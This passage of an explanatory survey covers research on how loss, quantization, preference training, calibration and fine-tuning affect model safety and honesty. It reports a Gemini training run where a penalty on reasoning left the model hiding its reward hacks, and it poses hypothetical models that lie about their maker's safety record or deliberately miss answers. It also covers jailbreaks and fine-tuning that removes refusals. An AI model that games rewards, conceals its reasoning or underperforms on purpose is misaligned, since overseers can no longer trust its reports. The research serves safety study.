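Kaya tested refusals in two ways. In one, the model had to continue a reply whose first eight tokens already complied with a harmful request. In the other, it received jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and chose its own opening. Two of the models changed significantly, each in only one of the tests:

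| Model and test | Version | Rise in loss, nats per token | Change in harmful or compliant replies, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, forced opening | 8 bits | 0.000 | +0.7 |
| | 4 bits, groups of 32 | 0.108 | +4.1 |
| | 4 and 6 bits mixed | 0.114 | +8.0 |
| | 4 bits, groups of 64 | 0.144 | +6.2 |
| | MXFP4, another 4-bit format | 0.265 | −0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks | 8 bits | 0.000 | −1.3 |
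| | 4 bits, groups of 64 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| | MXFP4 | 0.069 | −16.0 |

The Qwen version with the largest rise in loss showed no significant change in harmful replies. Llama complied with far fewer jailbreaks, although its loss rose much less. It also refused more innocent requests worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

To find the cause, Kaya replaced the rounding error with random weight changes of the same size. Some of these raised or lowered the refusal rate by several points, but on average they had almost no effect. Reversing the sign of the real rounding error reversed the change in behaviour, so that Llama's rate of complying with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points, although its loss hardly changed. Halving the rounding error roughly halved the change in behaviour.

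The curvature formula, ½hd², helps explain this. Because the distance d is squared, moving the weights equally far in opposite directions from a minimum raises the loss by the same amount. Halving the distance cuts the rise to a quarter, which for Llama would be about 0.01 nats. The refusal rate isn't at a minimum, so a small move can raise or lower it roughly in proportion to d. The loss therefore shows approximately how far a model has moved, but not whether it has become more or less safe. As moves get smaller, the change in loss also shrinks faster than the change in refusal rate.

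Kaya's evidence is limited to small models, and the measured size of the Qwen effect depends on who judges the replies. Harmful continuations rose by 6.2 points according to an AI judge, but by 19.4 points according to Kaya's own labels, with a 95% interval of 6 to 33. Comparing individual answers can also mislead, since the 8-bit versions changed the judged label on 3% to 10% of prompts with a forced opening but hardly changed the overall rate.

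### Preference training that removes refusals

Preference training can go wrong even when it reduces its own training loss. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Let Δ₊ be the change in the log-probability of the preferred answer since training began, and Δ₋ the same for the rejected answer. Then

DPO loss = −ln σ(β × (Δ₊ − Δ₋)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

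The constant β controls how strongly these changes affect the loss. Before training, both changes are zero and the DPO loss is ln 2, or about 0.693.

Only the difference between the two changes matters. With β = 0.1, suppose that the preferred answer loses 2 nats of log-probability and the rejected answer loses 6. The difference is 4, so the DPO loss falls to 0.513, exactly as it would if the preferred answer had gained 2 nats and the rejected one had lost 2. If both answers start at 10%, the outcomes are very different:

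| | Before training | Preferred answer gains 2 nats | Preferred answer loses 2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 10% | 73.9% | 1.4% |
| Rejected answer | 10% | 1.4% | 0.02% |
| All other answers | 80% | 24.8% | 98.6% |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.513 | 0.513 |

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred answers. It is harmless if the probability moves to answers with the same meaning. But when the researchers trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to a low of 1%, and "Yes" became much more likely.

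This happens because of how a model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a vector, and has another vector for each token in its vocabulary. It scores a token by multiplying matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the results. DPO on a single pair of tokens pushes the text's vector in the direction

vector of the preferred token − vector of the rejected token

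As a simplified example, suppose the first entry of a token's vector represents agreement and the second represents frequency. Let "No" be (−1, 0), "Never" (−1.5, 1) and "Yes" (1, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0.5, −1). A step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −1.75, of "No" by −0.5 and of "Yes" by +0.5. "Never" drops the most, as intended, but "Yes" gains on "No" because "Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so the step away from it is also a step toward agreement.

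Something similar can happen with whole refusals. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT write two answers to each harmful prompt, then used DPO to train the models towards refusing. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the training pushed the model away from one refusal and towards a very similar one. On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on new prompts.

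To identify the examples responsible, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal vectors over all the tokens of each answer, which gives S₊ for the preferred answer and S₋ for the rejected one. Their similarity score is

S₊ · S₋ − S₊ · S₊

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A high score predicts that the preferred answer will lose probability. Training on only the 5% of examples with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, prevented the collapse and increased refusals. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more than that refusals fell again. Throwing away at least 85% of the data is an expensive remedy. Training on more distinct pairs of answers from an existing dataset also avoided the problem.

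Another remedy is to add the ordinary loss on the preferred answers to the DPO loss. This also prevented the fall in refusals, though it raised them less than filtering did. A developer can also monitor this loss without training on it. Likelihood displacement is a fall in the probability the model gives to the preferred answers, so their ordinary loss would rise even while the DPO loss kept improving. It would not show whether the probability had gone to other refusals or to harmful answers.

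These experiments used small models trained only to refuse. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often made models better at following instructions, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in that kind of training.

### A penalty that taught silence

In reinforcement learning, developers can also discourage a model from showing a fault without removing the fault. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) to a model's written reasoning.

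Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, and openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Much of the 61% drop would then come from the model using fewer telltale words per hack rather than hacking less. A monitor that counted those words would have shown a large improvement.

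In a comparable run where the scoring no longer used the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. Both runs were small and separate from the training of any released model. The problem arose in reinforcement learning, so pretraining loss could not have revealed it, and detecting it required checking the solutions.

### Do safety scores measure more than capability?

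A safety test can also be too closely related to capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared many safety benchmarks with a general capability score across dozens of models. Many correlated strongly with capability, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

In Wee and colleagues' results, general accuracy and SafetyBench accuracy have a correlation of 0.98 across the seven 4-bit versions of Llama 3.1. Most of this correlation comes from the gap between five working models and two that are so badly damaged they can hardly answer questions about anything, including safety. But the base model and the fine-tuned model differ by less than 1 point in general accuracy and by 12 points on SafetyBench, so the benchmark also measures something that fine-tuning adds. Some of that may be skill at answering in the required format.

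Refusal rates depend much less on capability in Kadadekar's results. The study paired measures of quality with measures of safety in 36 combinations. In every combination, the two rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. Kaplan's audit of Claude models can't separate ability from conduct either, since that would require comparing models with equal capability but different safety training.

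### When a rise in loss is a useful warning

A very large rise in loss reliably indicates that something has broken. In Wee and colleagues' tests, plain rounding and GPTQ each raised Llama 3.1's loss by more than 2 nats per token, and both compressed versions failed at almost everything. One of Kaya's compressed versions of Qwen2.5-3B had a loss 9.3 nats higher than the original's, and Kaya excluded it as a failed build. Measuring the loss takes little compute and catches such failures before anyone spends time on safety tests.

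Rises of 0.04 to 0.3 nats are much harder to interpret. In Kaya's tests, some versions in that range became more compliant, some became less compliant, and others stayed about the same. In one case, fine-tuning made Llama 3.1 safer even though it raised the model's loss on Wikipedia text.

Loss gives a more specific warning when it is measured on refusals to harmful prompts. Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful prompt with a refusal 99% of the time, and compression lowers this to 60%. The loss on the first token of the refusal rises by 0.5 nats. Averaged over a refusal of 100 tokens, the rise is only 0.005 nats per token, and the change may not appear on harmless text. Anyone who has the harmful prompts can test the compressed model more directly by running it on them and counting the refusals. Kaya recommends comparing every compressed version with its original in this way, alongside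 an 8-bit version that shows how much the answers change when nothing important has changed.

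## Is a calibrated model an honest one?

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. It is honest if it asserts only what its own internal estimates support, and admits when they support nothing. A calibrated model can still produce many falsehoods, and can even deceive on purpose. The two properties are easy to confuse because a model whose stated confidence is accurate seems to give a truthful account of itself.

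### Why training on the loss produces calibration

Suppose a model gives 70% of its probability to a group of texts, but only 60% of real texts belong to that group. Scaling down the whole group's probabilities would lower the loss. Training keeps adjusting the weights to lower the loss, so such a simple mismatch is unlikely to last.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, measure this mismatch with a quantity δ. They divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors. Group A contains every text to which the model gives a probability above 1 ÷ (number of possible errors). Let p(A) be the share of real text that falls in A, and q(A) the probability that the model gives to A. Now multiply the model's probability for each text in A by a factor s, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. The loss becomes

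loss(s) = loss(1) − p(A) × ln s + ln(1 − q(A) + s × q(A))

The slope of this curve at s = 1 is q(A) − p(A), and δ is the size of the slope:

δ = |q(A) − p(A)|

In the example, δ is 0.1. A factor of 0.64 brings the group down to 60% and lowers the loss by 0.023 nats per text. If δ is zero, no small rescaling of this kind lowers the loss.

A small δ is a weak requirement. A model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero, although it has learned nothing. δ is also measured at only one threshold, whereas the expected calibration error (ECE) covers many levels of confidence.

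Nakkiran and colleagues extend the reasoning to the meaning of answers. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated about its most likely answer exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence in that answer would lower its loss. Training may not find such an adjustment, however. To make "Paris" less likely in every wording, the model has to change the probabilities of its first token, so it needs an estimate of what its answer will be before it starts writing. That estimate is easy to make for the capital of France but hard for a long calculation. This last step is a conjecture, which they support with partial proofs and experiments.

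### Why calibrated models produce falsehoods

To predict sentences about what a named person ate at a certain restaurant last Tuesday, a model should expect "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna". But if it writes a new sentence of this kind, the sentence will almost certainly be false. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) calculate how often to expect such plausible falsehoods, which they call hallucinations.

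Suppose the training data contain a million statements of such facts, and 200,000 of them state a fact that appears only once. Alan Turing devised a method that uses this share to estimate that about 20% of further real statements would contain new facts. A calibrated model therefore gives about 20% of its probability to statements that were not in its training data. The data provide no way to tell which of these are true, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

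The formal result holds for at least 99% of training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. It assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each document states at most one fact, and that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. If there are a million false lunches for every true one, the last two terms come to less than 0.01, and a calibrated model hallucinates at least 19% of the time. For birthdays, however, there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one. The third term is then 300 ÷ 364, or 0.82, and the formula guarantees nothing.

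Kalai and colleagues' 2025 theorem covers this case. It also allows for prompts and for "I don't know" as a valid reply:

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − 2 ÷ (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If a fifth of a billion training examples are birthdays that appear only once, a model with a δ of zero makes errors at least 18.9% of the time. The paper also proves that some calibrated model errs no more than 20.0% of the time, so the lower bound is nearly exact in this set-up.

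*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) confirmed the pattern in controlled simulations, where hallucination rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts seen only once in training. Miao and Kearns also deliberately made a model less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate.

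The bound does not apply to facts that appear often, such as the capitals of countries, or to arithmetic, which follows rules. It should not apply to most titles of books and articles either, because authors and catalogues repeat them. Models have still invented many references, so there must be other causes, such as a network's limited ability to store exact titles.

Kalai and colleagues therefore derive a more general bound from the task of judging whether a text is valid. Imagine a test that mixes valid texts with an equal number of random errors. The model classifies a text as valid if it gives it a probability above 1 ÷ (number of possible errors). Then

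error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid texts ÷ possible errors) − δ

The factor of 2 follows from the two ways a model can misclassify a text. When it misclassifies an error as valid, that error makes up 1 ÷ (2 × number of errors) of the test, but the model generates it with at least twice that probability. The model can also misclassify a valid text as an error, by giving it too little probability. A calibrated model gives the texts below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in real text. Valid texts can account for only a little of that probability, so the rest goes to errors. A model that misclassifies 10% of the test texts will therefore make errors in about 20% of the texts it generates.

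Judging whether an answer is valid can be hard even when no fact is missing. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It processes text as tokens rather than individual letters, which makes it a poor model for this task. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its reasoning, counted correctly.

Neither bound makes hallucination inevitable, because a model can abstain, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. But it gives that reply far more often than real text does, so its δ is large. A model can therefore become more honest by becoming less calibrated in this sense, and worse calibration after post-training isn't always a bad sign.

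### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach models to abstain, yet many models still guess after it. Kalai and colleagues blame how developers grade them. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers this way.

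"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how it will be scored. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a stated threshold. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so guessing scores better than abstaining on average only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how such scoring would change a developer's incentives. They gave four models 4,326 factual questions, with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under the stated penalty, a model lost 1 point for each wrong answer.

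| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Same, with safeguard | Score under stated penalty | Same, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The penalised score favours using the safeguard, whereas accuracy favours leaving it out. The penalty would have favoured the safeguard even if the question had not mentioned it, but stating the penalty also lets a model respond to it. GPT-5's score without the safeguard rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question mentioned the penalty.

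This shows that accuracy scores discourage abstention, but not that they are the main reason models hallucinate. Developers sometimes accept a lower score. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on these questions than the older o4-mini, which answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a threshold, and that sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstaining leaves no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess".

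A more serious problem is that models may not follow the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more, but their average abstention rate fell by 5.5 percentage points. When an added line told the models to reply only with their answer or "I abstain", the rate still fell, by 0.8 points. At a threshold of 0.75, adding that line raised the rate from 20% to 91%.

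Moon then told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. A high abstention rate can therefore reflect the wording of the prompt and have little to do with what the model could have answered. Larger models do better. The four in the table abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points, even they would have scored higher by never answering.

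### Which models are calibrated, and in what sense?

In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress that a model's token probabilities, the confidence it states in words, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing are not interchangeable. One can be calibrated while another isn't. Much of the apparent disagreement about base models comes from confusing these three, or from using "base model" to mean different things.

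Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 experiments on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, using trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. They measured confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. Base models that answered immediately were nearly always well calibrated, and small ones were about as well calibrated as large ones. Base models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were underconfident. On the easier problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it appeared in too few of the samples to match that accuracy.

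Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report much worse results in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. On competition mathematics, every model they tested had an ECE above 0.3. But the "base model" in their main comparison is Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode, which had already gone through post-training. They also measured confidence differently.

| Source | Model | Where the confidence comes from | Result |
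|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's report on GPT-4 | GPT-4 before post-training | Probability of the token A, B, C or D | Well calibrated |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Base models, immediate answers | Share of sampled answers with the same meaning | Well calibrated |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Base models, step-by-step mathematics | Share of sampled answers with the same meaning | Underconfident |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, already post-trained | Token probabilities | ECE of 0.311 |
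| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, already post-trained | Confidence stated in words | ECE of 0.435 |

These results are compatible, because pretraining calibrates a model's next-token probabilities but does not make its statement "I am 90% sure" accurate.

Post-training can damage the calibration that pretraining produced. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned with the ordinary loss on example conversations were fairly well calibrated, but the version that had also gone through preference training (DPO) was not.

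Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it rewards correct answers. Suppose that, given a model's evidence, one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. If the model samples answers in those proportions, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always gives the first answer, it is right 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes the model to always give the first answer, so its confidence, measured by how often it gives that answer, approaches 100% while its accuracy reaches only 60%.

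Ma and colleagues observed such a rise in certainty during reinforcement learning, when average confidence on a hard mathematics competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They conclude that calibration got worse, but their results are mixed. Across five benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and the ECE from token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248. Their case relies on a separate measure of overconfidence, which rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their formula, this measure is the part of the ECE that comes from overconfident groups, so it can't be larger than the ECE. Many of the published values are larger, which makes the rise hard to interpret.

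Outsiders can't easily check the calibration of the leading models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the published reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None included a calibration result, although OpenAI had published one for GPT-4.

### Paying a model to state its confidence

Developers can try to improve the calibration of a model's stated confidence by using rewards in training. Ma and colleagues gave separate rewards for the solution and for the confidence stated after it, which cut the ECE of stated confidence to 0.128, with accuracy at 60.8%.

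A single combined reward is riskier. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, study rewards that depend on the stated confidence c. One family pays

1 − k(1 − c)² for a correct answer, and −kc² for a wrong one

The constant k sets how much calibration counts. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, the model does best by stating a confidence of c = p, which earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. For k = 1 this is p², so a better chance of being right always earns more. For k = 2 it is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0. With k = 2, an honest attempt at a question the model has a 30% chance of getting right earns −0.12 on average, which is less than the model would earn by answering wrongly on purpose.

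Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B with several such rewards. One of their datasets asks questions about supplied documents, some of which the researchers had removed:

| Reward | Accuracy, easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| 1 + ln c if correct, ln(1 − c) if wrong | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

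Accuracy fell proportionally most on hard questions, as the calculation predicts. Some models output "Unknown" with zero confidence. When the reward covered only calibration, accuracy fell to nearly zero, because a model that gives only wrong answers, each with zero confidence, is perfectly calibrated. The incentive doesn't always take effect, though. On another dataset, of mathematics problems, setting k = 2 barely reduced accuracy.

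Tan and colleagues also give exact conditions under which a reward can't pay for wrong answers. If f(c) is the reward for a correct answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one, then

f′(c) ÷ (c − 1) = g′(c) ÷ c ≤ 0 for every c, and f ≥ g as c approaches 0

The first condition makes it best to state the true probability. The k = 2 reward meets this condition but not the second, since at zero confidence a correct answer gets −1 and a wrong one gets 0. Rewards that meet both conditions are closely related to Kalai and colleagues' penalties. Adding up the scores under those penalties over all thresholds from 0 to the stated confidence c, with weight 2(1 − t) for threshold t, gives the k = 1 reward.

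### Calibration over long texts

Calibration on single answers doesn't guarantee that a model stays calibrated as it generates text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy calibrated if its average loss on its own text equals its loss on human text. Braverman and colleagues made this comparison for GPT-2.

Cao and colleagues tested base models with 0.4 to 72 billion weights on encyclopedia articles, stories and code, in samples of up to 1,024 tokens. The loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly from one token to the next, but the models' uncertainty about their own text kept growing. For ordinary text, the gap between the two scaled with model size to the power of roughly −0.05, so a model ten times larger would have a gap only about 11% smaller. For code, the power was about −0.3, so the same increase in size would halve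 the gap.

Their explanation, like the hallucination bounds, involves how much of the training data appears only once. A model must give some probability to such things. If it generates one of them, it has had few examples of what comes next, and its text can go off course. Ordinary language has so many rare words and ideas that more data keeps adding new ones, while code has fewer.

The usual remedy is to block improbable tokens when the model generates text, which makes the text more coherent but less varied and raises the loss on human text. Instruction tuning has a similar effect, and Cao and colleagues found that it leaves the largest models with too little uncertainty. They prove that the problem can in principle be corrected without raising the loss, but this requires predicting the future uncertainty of every possible continuation, which is impractical. Even a perfect correction would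 not make the text true, because an invented biography can be exactly as surprising, token by token, as a real one.

### Calibrated and dishonest

*The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a common mismatch between what a model computes and what it asserts. In its example, a model has 60% confidence in a date for the invention of the steam engine but states the date without qualification. That confidence may be perfectly calibrated, but the reader sees only an answer that sounds certain.

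Deliberate deception can also leave calibration intact. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. For each one, its internal estimates give one answer a 90% probability, and that answer is correct 900 times, so the estimates are perfectly calibrated. But 50 of the questions concern the safety record of the company that built the model, and on those the model asserts the answer that its estimates rate as less likely. About 45 of these 50 assertions are false. The internal estimates haven't changed, so their ECE is still zero.

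Checking the stated confidence instead would catch this model if it claimed to be 90% sure of those 50 answers, but it wouldn't catch every deceptive model. A model able to answer all 1,000 questions correctly could deliberately get 300 wrong, chosen at random, and attach "70% confident" to every answer. It would be right 70% of the time, so its stated confidence would also be perfectly calibrated. Someone who saw only its answers couldn't tell it from an honest model that knows less.

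A measure closer to honesty compares what a model expresses with its internal confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) describes one such measure, "faithful calibration". For each response, it computes

1 − average over sentences of |decisiveness of the wording − internal confidence|

The flat statement about the steam engine has a decisiveness of 1 and an internal confidence of 0.6, so it scores 0.6. The measure doesn't require an answer key, and a model can get a perfect score with wrong answers if the confidence it expresses matches its internal confidence. But the score depends on a trustworthy reading of internal confidence, which may be hard to get from a deceptive model.

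*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares the confidence stated by a model that forecasts events with a probe that estimates from the model's internal state whether its answer is correct. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. The probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. The two were equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, so adjusting the stated numbers with a simple formula might have worked as well. The gap in calibration is evidence of distorted reporting, but not of an intention to mislead. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) likewise distinguishes errors caused by uncertainty from strategic deception, and argues for testing confidence measures specifically on deceptive behaviour.

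An honest model can also be dangerous even if its average calibration is good. Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions, always with 90% confidence. It is right on 90% of 9,900 ordinary questions, but on only 20 of 100 questions about dangerous combinations of medicines. Its overall accuracy is 89.3%, so its ECE is 0.007, which most people would consider excellent. On the medicine questions alone, its ECE is 0.70. Anyone can measure calibration separately for a particular subject, but they have to think of testing it and collect enough questions with known answers.

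### What calibration is good for

Calibrated confidence is valuable where the main danger is honest error. It lets people estimate the number of mistakes before they know which answers are wrong. Suppose a hospital's model gives 1,000 answers, and past checks show that it is calibrated on such questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 30 |
| 80% | 300 | 60 |
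| 50% | 100 | 50 |

The hospital can expect about 140 errors. If staff check only the 100 least certain answers, they can catch about 50 of those errors. The hospital can also have the model abstain or pass the question to a person when its confidence is below a threshold, such as 75%. In a system of several AI agents, each agent can use the same rule to decide when to stop and ask. All this works only if the model's confidence varies with its accuracy and the model isn't choosing its stated confidence to mislead people.

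Moon tested a rule of this kind that works outside the model. A program asked each model in a new conversation whether its answer was correct, converted the reply into a calibrated probability using questions with known answers, and accepted the answer only if the probability exceeded the threshold. The rule clearly beat the models' own decisions at a threshold of 0.5 when Moon calibrated it on questions from the test itself. It did worse than the models' own decisions at a threshold of 0.75 when Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another.

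## Does the shape of the loss landscape show how firmly safety training holds?

Loss and calibration describe a model as it is now. A developer may also want to know whether its safety training will survive further training, because even harmless examples can undo it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues trained the chat model Qwen 2.5 7B on 100 ordinary instructions and answers, after which it complied with 64% of harmful requests, up from 7%. Several groups have studied how a model's safety changes as its weights change, looking for the cause and for a warning sign.

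### Safety basins

Researchers probe a landscape by moving the model's weights in a chosen direction and recording a score at increasing distances. The score can be the loss or a measure of safety.

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open chat models in random directions. The models were Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with 7 to 8 billion weights. The moves were scaled so that a move of 0.1 changed each layer by a tenth of its size. They then gave each altered model 80 harmful requests and counted the replies that contained no refusal phrase. Small moves left all four models about as safe as before, but beyond some distance safety dropped almost in a single step. They called the region where safety barely changed the "safety basin".

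They summarised each basin by its average depth, on a scale where 100 is completely safe, and proposed this score as a forecast of the damage from fine-tuning. The evidence for that is thin:

| | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Basin score | 85.3 | 73.3 |
| Harmful requests complied with, before fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| After 10 harmful examples | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| After 100 harmful examples | 95.4% | 96.7% |

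Llama 2 has the better score and kept slightly more of its safety, but these are only two models, and both lost nearly all of it. Adding 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones made far more difference, and kept Llama 2 at 0.2%. The score depends on the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) as well as the weights. An early Mistral model scored 74.1 with its default system prompt and 20.8 without one.

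Peng and colleagues thought the steep edge was unique to safety, because other abilities declined gradually in their tests. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, attribute the difference to how the tests were scored. They also found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge when they marked each generated answer right or wrong, but found smooth curves when they based the scores on the probabilities of the answers.

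This can happen if a model always writes its most probable opening, which is either a refusal or an agreement. If a change in the weights lowers the probability of refusal from 99% to 51%, the model still refuses every time, but at 49% it always complies. The loss on the refusal rises smoothly from 0.01 nats to 0.67 and then 0.71, so tracking it would reveal the change earlier than counting refusals. Chen, Wei and colleagues doubt that such thresholds are the whole explanation, because models inside a basin often reworded their answers and still got them right.

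### What random noise can guarantee

Chen, Wei and colleagues also turn the width of a basin into a lower bound on safety after fine-tuning. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, and let p be the average safety score of the resulting models. Now fine-tune the original, so that its weights move a total distance D, and add the same kind of noise again. Then

average safety after fine-tuning ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

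where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

The bound comes from the worst case. If 90% of the noisy models around the original are safe, the worst case is that all the unsafe ones lie beyond a flat boundary 1.28σ from the original, and fine-tuning moves the model straight towards it. No other arrangement loses safety faster, so the bound holds for any fine-tuning data, harmful or not.

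For Qwen 2.5 7B, the paper uses σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9. The bound then works out as follows:

| Distance moved | Fine-tuning that moved this far | Guaranteed safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | | 83% |
| 0.003 | | 61% |
| 0.01 | | 2% |
| 0.071 | A short run on harmful examples | 0% |
| 3.14 | A run on the harmless Alpaca dataset | 0% |

The bound is true but far too loose to reassure anyone about real fine-tuning. The paper is also inconsistent about σ, which it gives elsewhere as 0.01 and 0.03. Even a σ of 0.03 would guarantee only 14% safety after the harmful run and none after the Alpaca run.

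The harmful run moved the weights 0.071 in one direction, about 24 times as far as the noise that the model tolerates typically moves them in any particular direction. That noise has a total length of about 251, but it spreads over some 7 billion directions, so it typically moves the weights by only 0.003 in each (√(7 billion) × 0.003 ≈ 251). It is therefore misleading to compare the runs with the noise's total length, as Chen, Wei and colleagues do when they argue that both runs stayed well inside the basin.

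In the paper's own measurements, the shape of the landscape depended heavily on direction. It was flat for a long way along random directions. Along the worst direction the researchers could find, the model had lost every ability at the smallest step they tried. Along the direction of harmful fine-tuning, safety collapsed early while mathematics and coding held up.

A developer could try to widen the basin by adding noise to the weights during training. Chen, Wei and colleagues did this with a model of 127 million weights. Its loss on web text was at first slightly higher than an ordinary model's, 2.97 against 2.94, but after fine-tuning on Alpaca its loss was lower, 3.37 against 3.49, so it forgot less of what it had learned in pretraining. The experiment didn't test whether the method would preserve refusals in a large chat model.

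### How harmless training can drift into sensitive directions

If safety depends on only a few directions in weight space, it is odd that ordinary fine-tuning weakens it. In a model with a billion weights and 100 sensitive directions, a random change to the weights has, on average, only a ten-millionth of its squared length in those directions.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an explanation. They measure safety by the loss on ideal answers to safety-related prompts, and assume that the safety-trained model is at a minimum of that loss. For a small change Δ in the weights,

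rise in safety loss ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, holds the curvature in every direction. In a single direction this is the familiar ½hd². Their theory applies when F is large in only a few directions, fine-tuning starts out at right angles to them, and the slope of the fine-tuning loss turns towards them as the weights change.

Two weights, x and y, are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose that x has no effect on the safety loss, that the safety loss has a curvature of 100 along y, and that the fine-tuning loss near the start is −x + xy. Both weights start at zero, where the fine-tuning loss slopes only along x. Once x has grown, lowering y also reduces the fine-tuning loss, so training begins to move y. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about −t²/2, so the safety loss has risen by about ½ × 100 × (t²/2)², or 12.5t⁴.

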